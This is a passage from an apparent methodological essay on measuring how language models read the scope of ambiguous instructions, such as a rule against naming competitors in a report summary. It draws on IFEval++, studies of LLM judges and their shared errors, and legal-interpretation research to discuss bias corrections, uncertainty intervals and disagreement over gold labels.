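| Asking, then watching | Whether the model can state a reading, and whether it acts on it | The answer depends on how the question is put |
| Matched responses | Which reading a judge or reward model favours | The responses may differ in quality as well as scope |
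| Internal states | Whether the model holds information about scope, and whether its output depends on it | The model may not use what a probe finds, and an alteration may work by another route |

A minimal pair might be the competitor rule with and without the words "in the summary". If competitors' names disappear from the later sections when those words are removed, the words affected the behaviour. But removing them also shortens the prompt and deletes a mention of the summary, and either change could have caused the difference. A control pair, such as "in the summary" and "within the summary", changes the wording but not the scope. If the results shift just as much between these two, the original difference is weak evidence about scope.

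The continuation test needs a clear version of each reading. For AmbiEnt, the dataset of ambiguous sentences, Liu and colleagues had models write 100 continuations of each clear version d. They then compared how probable each continuation c was after d and after the ambiguous sentence a:

average of log P(c | d) − log P(c | a)

A small value means the ambiguous sentence leads to much the same text as that clear version. Style also affects the measure, so a reading can look improbable because its continuations are formal. The measure can also disagree with other tests. FLAN-T5 ranked first among the four models tested this way, but reviewers judged none of its written explanations of the readings correct.

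Asking a model which reading is right requires no access to its probabilities, but the answers can be inconsistent. For 76% of the pairs of readings in AmbiEnt, GPT-4 agreed both that the sentence could have either meaning and that each meaning was the only possible one. Even a consistent answer may not match what the model does, since models judged stored preferences less accurately when they also had to write a response. The tester should put the question and the task in separate conversations, because the answer may otherwise change the behaviour being tested.

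Matched responses test a judge or reward model. Suppose report A never names a competitor and report B names competitors only outside the summary. Let L be a prompt that limits the rule to the summary and G a prompt that applies it to the whole report. With r for the score:

scope effect = [r(L,B) − r(L,A)] − [r(G,B) − r(G,A)]

The subtraction removes any preference that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as extra points for B's more specific detail.

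A tester can make such responses by having a language model break one requirement with the smallest possible edit, using a prompt from *Rubrics to Tokens*. The paper also sorts requirements into global and local, but these categories don't match the readings discussed here. It lists word limits as global and banned words as local, so a 50-word limit on the summary could count as global, and a ban on names throughout the report could count as local.

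Tests of internal states also need a check on behaviour. Thavarasa and Sukumar examined a model's activations in a given language only if the model followed the rule in that language at least 85% of the time. Without that condition, they might have searched for the mechanism behind a skill the model didn't have.

### A test of the competitor rule

A full test of the competitor rule could combine minimal pairs with a check of each part of the report. The tester writes 500 briefs, each about a different company and its competitors. Every prompt asks for a summary, a market section and an outlook section, each of which must compare the company with its main competitor. That makes the rule's condition true in all three, so a model can't comply by leaving competitors out.

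Each brief appears in three versions:

- **Unstated scope:** "Begin with a summary. If you mention a competitor, do not name it. Then cover the market and the outlook."
- **Stated local scope:** the same text, with "In the summary" before the rule.
- **Stated global scope:** the same text, with "Throughout the report" before the rule.

A fourth version omits the rule. Unless the model names competitors in both the summary and the later sections of that version, the tester can't learn much from the brief and drops it. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), a study of how a model turns words like "slightly" into numbers, lists the lack of such a baseline among its gaps. It never tested an instruction to increase something without a word for how much.

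A program then searches the summary and the later sections separately for competitors' names and nicknames. It records only where the names appear, so it doesn't have to interpret the rule. The counts below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Where names appear (illustrative counts) | Unstated scope | Stated local scope | Stated global scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later sections only | 260 | 425 | 150 |
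| Nowhere | 190 | 25 | 300 |
| Summary, with or without later sections | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The model appears to have read the unstated rule locally in 52% of the reports and globally in 38%, and to have failed to carry it out in 10%. But the last column shows that the model often let names into the later sections even when the prompt banned them throughout. So some of the 260 reports that look like local readings are probably global readings that the model failed to carry out.

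The stated versions make it possible to correct for this. Let u, l and g be the shares of reports that name competitors only in the later sections when the scope is unstated, local and global. If p is the share of local readings in the unstated version, then:

u = p × l + (1 − p) × g

p = (u − g) / (l − g) = (0.52 − 0.30) / (0.85 − 0.30) = 0.40

The estimate is now 40% local and 60% global, which reverses the order. The model failed to produce the right pattern in 15% of reports with a stated local scope and 40% of those with a stated global scope. Together, these figures imply failed execution in 30% of all reports, with 6% from local readings and 24% from global ones.

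For the uncertainty in p, let V(x) = x(1 − x) / 500, the variance of a share x measured on 500 reports:

standard error of p = √[V(u) + (1 − p)² V(g) + p² V(l)] / (l − g) = 0.048

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. A similar calculation gives the interval for failed execution.

| Illustrative estimate | At face value | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
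| Local readings | 52% | 40% | 31% to 49% |
| Global readings | 38% | 60% | 51% to 69% |
| Failed executions, of either reading | 10% | 30% | 26% to 34% |

The corrected failures overlap with the readings, because a model that fails to carry out a rule has still read it one way or the other. These intervals are calculated as if the three sets of reports were independent, although they share the same briefs. A better method is to draw briefs at random with replacement, keep all the reports from each brief together, and repeat the calculation many times. Jang and colleagues resampled their own test cases this way 2,000 times.

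### Why the test needs stated scopes

Suppose another model produces the same split of 260, 190 and 50 reports both when the scope is unstated and when the prompt applies the rule to the whole report. Its results for the stated local scope are as before. Then g is 0.52 and p is zero. This model always read the unstated rule globally but carried it out in only 38% of the reports. Testing only the unstated version can't distinguish this model from the one that read the rule locally 40% of the time.

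If a model names competitors only in the later sections just as often under one stated scope as under the other, l and g are equal. The formula then divides by zero and can't estimate the readings.

The correction assumes that a model follows an inferred scope as reliably as a stated one. It may not, since "throughout the report" also serves as a reminder. The correction also assumes that there are only two readings, which the last row of the counts partially checks. Under both stated versions, a name appears in the summary 10% of the time, so any mixture of the two readings should give the same rate. If the rate were 25% under the unstated version, the model might be applying the rule only to the sections that come after it.

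The checker's mistakes need a similar correction, particularly if it is a language model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into the estimate instead of treating its verdicts as the truth. The simplest correction of this kind is:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If a judge detects names in 90% of the sections that have them and in 5% of those that don't, a reported rate of 56% corresponds to a true rate of 60%. The study also allows the judge's reliability to vary between kinds of output. That would matter here if nicknames were more common in the later sections and the judge often missed them.

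### Small changes of wording in IFEval++

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; ACL 2026) extends IFEval into IFEval++, which tests whether a model still follows its instructions after small changes to the prompt. IFEval++ has nine variations of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. One original prompt asks for a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words. Three of the variations reword the prompt, three add a compatible constraint, such as plain text with blank lines between paragraphs, and three change the constraint or the task, for example by asking for around 450 words instead.

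The main score, reliable@10, counts a case only if the model passes the original and all nine variations. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open. Each of the table's three middle columns gives the percentage of cases in which the model passed the original and all three variations of one kind.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Constraint added | Constraint or task changed | All ten |
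|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative fall, at 61.8%. Its score dropped 35.8 points from 58.0%. GPT-5 had the smallest relative fall, at 18.3%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be steadier.

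Passing ten prompts is also harder than passing one, even for a model whose behaviour doesn't depend on wording. If GPT-5 passed each prompt 95.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all ten in only 66% of cases. It actually scored 78.4%, so its failures cluster in particular cases. The reworded column is the best guide to the effect of wording alone, because the other variations can make the task harder.

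In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues varied the word limits in 48 prompts from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. A change as small as "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures. A model that interprets one of those limits correctly surely interprets the other correctly too, so these look like failures of execution.

When asked, Qwen3-8B stated confidence levels that barely predicted which prompts it would follow, with an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A probe on its activations did better, at 0.76, but still made many errors.

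### Whether a model has one reading

IFEval++ gives reason to doubt that a model has a single, fixed reading of an instruction, although it doesn't test scope directly. If small changes in wording can alter whether a model follows a word limit, they could also alter whether it applies a rule locally. It is safer to report how often a model applies a rule locally, over a stated range of wordings, than to say simply that it does.

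Models with the same average can still behave differently. Suppose a tester writes ten versions of the unstated rule and runs each one many times. One model might read every version locally in half of its runs, while another reads five versions locally every time and the other five globally every time. Both models choose the local reading 50% of the time overall, but the first is unpredictable even when the prompt stays the same, while a developer could make the second reliable by choosing the right wording.

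This instability can be hard to tell from genuine ambiguity. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), which examines whether models can identify the requirements that an automatic verifier can check, argues that ambiguity should make all the models uncertain. Instead, it found that models confidently gave opposite answers, and that the same model changed its answer when given a paraphrase with the same meaning.

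The reversals are stronger evidence than confidence. People and models often settle on one reading of an ambiguous sentence without noticing the other, so their confidence is a poor sign that the sentence is clear. But a reversal is informative only if the paraphrase preserves the scope. For example, moving "in one line" from the end of an instruction to the start can change what it applies to.

### One template, many prompts

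The 500 briefs in the worked test all contain the same few sentences, so the interval of 31% to 49% reflects variation between briefs, not between wordings. Even 50,000 briefs would only make the estimate for that one template more precise. A test with 20 wordings and 25 briefs for each would show more about how the model treats rules of this kind, though the tester would also have to resample the wordings when calculating the interval.

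A template can also contain a flaw that affects every prompt made from it, as happened in research on how people read laws. In *Statutory Interpretation From The Outside*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022) tested 4,500 people on a range of interpretive rules. One question used a law under which people "may park cars, mopeds, and trucks on weekends". More than 70% took "on weekends" to cover all three kinds of vehicle, apparently preferring to apply a final phrase to a whole list.

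Randall and Solan (2023), in *Legal Ambiguities*, pointed out that "on weekends" describes the parking, not the vehicles. Nobody speaks of "trucks on weekends" as a kind of truck, so the narrow reading was never really available. In their comparison, people chose the wide reading 91.5% of the time for phrases like this one and 76.3% of the time for phrases that can describe a noun, such as "with permit stickers". The second result shows a real preference for wide scope, which the original question couldn't have shown because it didn't offer a plausible narrow reading. A template for testing language models also needs to be checked to make sure that both readings are possible.

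### Judges that share the misreading

If a judge and the model it assesses both apply the unstated competitor rule to the whole report, the judge will approve every report without names and reject those that correctly apply the rule to only part of the text. The model will then appear to interpret the rule correctly every time. The worked test avoids this problem by recording only where names appear.

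When a judge has to interpret the rule, adding more judges may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing text. The judges assessed 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion from seven human-labeled benchmarks. On the errors that Jev made most confidently, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent.

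On criteria with graded levels, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Some of this could come from noisy labels or from scoring conventions that only the human raters knew. The study didn't test scope, but it shows that judges with very different designs can make the same mistakes. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) adds that agreement alone can't show that judges are independent, because they may have learned from the same data.

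Shared errors can also distort comparisons between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same family, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. It recommends measuring each judge's errors separately for each model it assesses. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught weak models' errors well but missed too many errors by stronger models, which were more similar to it. For a test of scope, people would need to label some reports from every model compared.

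### When people disagree about scope

A test that marks readings right or wrong needs a correct answer, often called a gold label, and people don't always agree on one. Randall and Solan asked American adults about sentences such as "Athletes and photographers with their gear waited by the van." In 89.4% of the answers, both groups had gear (the wide reading), and in 9.0% only the photographers did (the narrow reading). When "cameras" replaced "gear", the wide reading fell to 77.8% and the narrow reading rose to 21.2%. Only 63 people completed this experiment, but the shift was statistically clear.

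If the gold label is the reading that most people choose, an average person would score about 78% on sentences like the one with cameras. A model that always picked the majority reading would score 100%, but it might still not recognise that another reading exists. A model that scored 75% might just vary as much as people do. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* makes a similar point about vague words. If people also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as nearly the same, a model that does so may be reflecting ordinary English.

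Context can change how people read the same words. Chen (2025), in *Do Linguistic Canons Matter?*, showed about 1,500 people a list of offences that ended with "involving a minor". In one version the list came from a law on harsher sentences, and in the other it defined what a research group was counting. People were far more likely to include offences against adults when the list was part of the law. The two situations differ in many ways, so it isn't clear what caused the change, but a gold label assigned to the phrase without its context would have been wrong in one of them.

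Written guidelines may not produce agreement either. Chen gave some participants the rule that a phrase at the end of a list usually applies only to the last item, along with an example and a warning that this depends on context. The rule made no detectable difference, and the change was no more than 4.2 percentage points in any comparison. A company that gives its labellers a similar rule should check whether they use it.

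Chen also asks what would make a reading of a law correct, and considers the author's intent and the audience's understanding. With instructions to a language model, a tester can often ask the user what they meant, while a poll of readers shows what a system could reasonably have inferred. If the user meant the rule to cover only the summary but nine in ten readers took it to cover the whole report, the global reading fails the user but is little evidence of poor comprehension.

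In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement about rules by having a panel of models judge whether responses complied with a rule, then calculating the entropy of the verdicts. With two possible verdicts, entropy is 1 bit for an even split, 0.47 for a nine-to-one split and 0 for a unanimous panel. Rewriting the rules made the verdicts more consistent, as did telling the panel how to interpret them. But entropy is also low when the models share a misreading, so the measure can miss ambiguity that people would notice.

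In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, two annotators checked 599 formulas and at first disagreed on three. After discussion, they accepted one that all six judge models had rejected. They couldn't agree on another, so the study left it out of the reference set. Leaving out one formula in 599 does little harm, but a test of scope that left out every sentence annotators couldn't agree on would lose many of the sentences it is meant to examine.

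The alternative is to keep those sentences and accept more than one reading. In AmbiEnt, people who had to choose a single label often disagreed, but on average 93.7% of them accepted every genuine reading once they saw the readings written out. They also accepted 46.7% of the decoys, which were loose paraphrases of the original sentence, so they were fairly lenient. For the unstated competitor rule, a test could accept a report that names competitors only in the later sections or not at all, and fail any report that names one in the summary.
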